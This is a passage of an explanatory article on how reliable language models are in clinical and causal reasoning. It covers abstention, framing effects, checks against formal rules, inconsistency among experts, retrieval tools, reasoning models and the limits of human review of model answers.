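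A model can also abstain when it is unsure, for example when it gives different answers to repeated versions of a question. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its answers vary on 40 of those 100 and on 110 of the other 900. Abstaining on those 150 questions would leave 60 errors among 850 answers, reducing the error rate from 10% to about 7%. The remaining 60 errors are ones the model repeats consistently. Kim and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in every leading model they examined, although about half of their questions included an option to seek more information.

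Whether a model abstains can also depend on how a case is told, when it shouldn't. In the aneurysm study, Claude never declined to commit when the prompt described the patient in the third person, but it declined in 13 of 67 cases when an anxious patient told the same story. Abstaining more often also makes a model less useful. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied models that revised their risk estimates as intensive-care records grew. When showing a model its earlier estimate changed the new one, it made the new one worse more often than better. A filter that accepted only well-supported revisions improved reliability but accepted fewer revisions.

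The most demanding check is to compare the model's answers with an explicit causal model of the target domain. For the hospital, three variables and a few probabilities would be enough. The system proposed in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* takes a similar approach to clinical trials, but uses formal eligibility rules instead of causal ones. It derives the decision and the reasons from the same rules, so the reasons reflect the basis for the decision.

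This guarantee does not cover the translation of the patient's record into the formal system. The explicit causal model can also be wrong. If its designer treats high blood pressure after treatment as if the patient had arrived with it, the check will reject correct answers and approve wrong ones. For labour-market predictions, where experts disagree about the causal graph, the deployer may need to check the model's answers against several graphs and treat a prediction as unsettled when the graphs give different results.

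### Whether experts, tools and review do better

Human experts are inconsistent too, as ordinary people were on the stew question. Prosperi and colleagues asked six specialists to rate HIV cases and answers written by language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.54 for questions about associations, 0.46 for interventions and 0.33 for counterfactuals. The physicians in Kim and colleagues' study got a third of the questions wrong, although other physicians had judged the questions suitable for new medical graduates.

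It would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model, but a comparison with doctors should consider how errors spread as well as how often they occur. Different doctors make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice one. If 150 health systems use the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer, and asking the model again won't provide an independent opinion. But a developer who finds the error can correct it everywhere at once.

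Tools clearly helped with foreign guidelines, but supplying a document doesn't always make answers more consistent. When Prosperi and colleagues attached papers or guidelines about HIV drugs, the agreement among GPT-4o's answers to repeated questions fell from 0.77 to 0.68, and among Llama 3.3's from 0.96 to 0.78. The imaging guidelines contained the answer, whereas a general document on HIV treatment may not have. A retrieval tool is therefore most useful when the user already knows which document should answer the question.

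The evidence on whether written reasoning helps is mixed. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost at least 26. But on Kim and colleagues' questions, DeepSeek-R1 did only 2 points better than DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model. R1 also came second to last among the six models on Cho and colleagues' treatment decisions, and longer reasoning gave no reliable benefit in EconCausal.

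There is even less evidence that human review catches these errors. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared two small models with a hospital's cancer specialists on 17 patients. One model agreed with the specialists about whether to attempt a cure in 16 cases and the other in 10. In one case, a model's output led the specialists to correct their own oversight, not a model error. The output highlighted a finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the specialists amended their recommendation.

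A reviewer who sees only a model's fluent explanation may also be checking reasons that had little to do with the decision. Researchers could measure the value of review by giving doctors a mix of correct and incorrect model answers, with explanations for only some of them, and counting how many errors the doctors catch in familiar and unfamiliar specialties. The experiment would also test whether similar-sounding explanations lead people to trust a model where its accuracy doesn't justify that trust.
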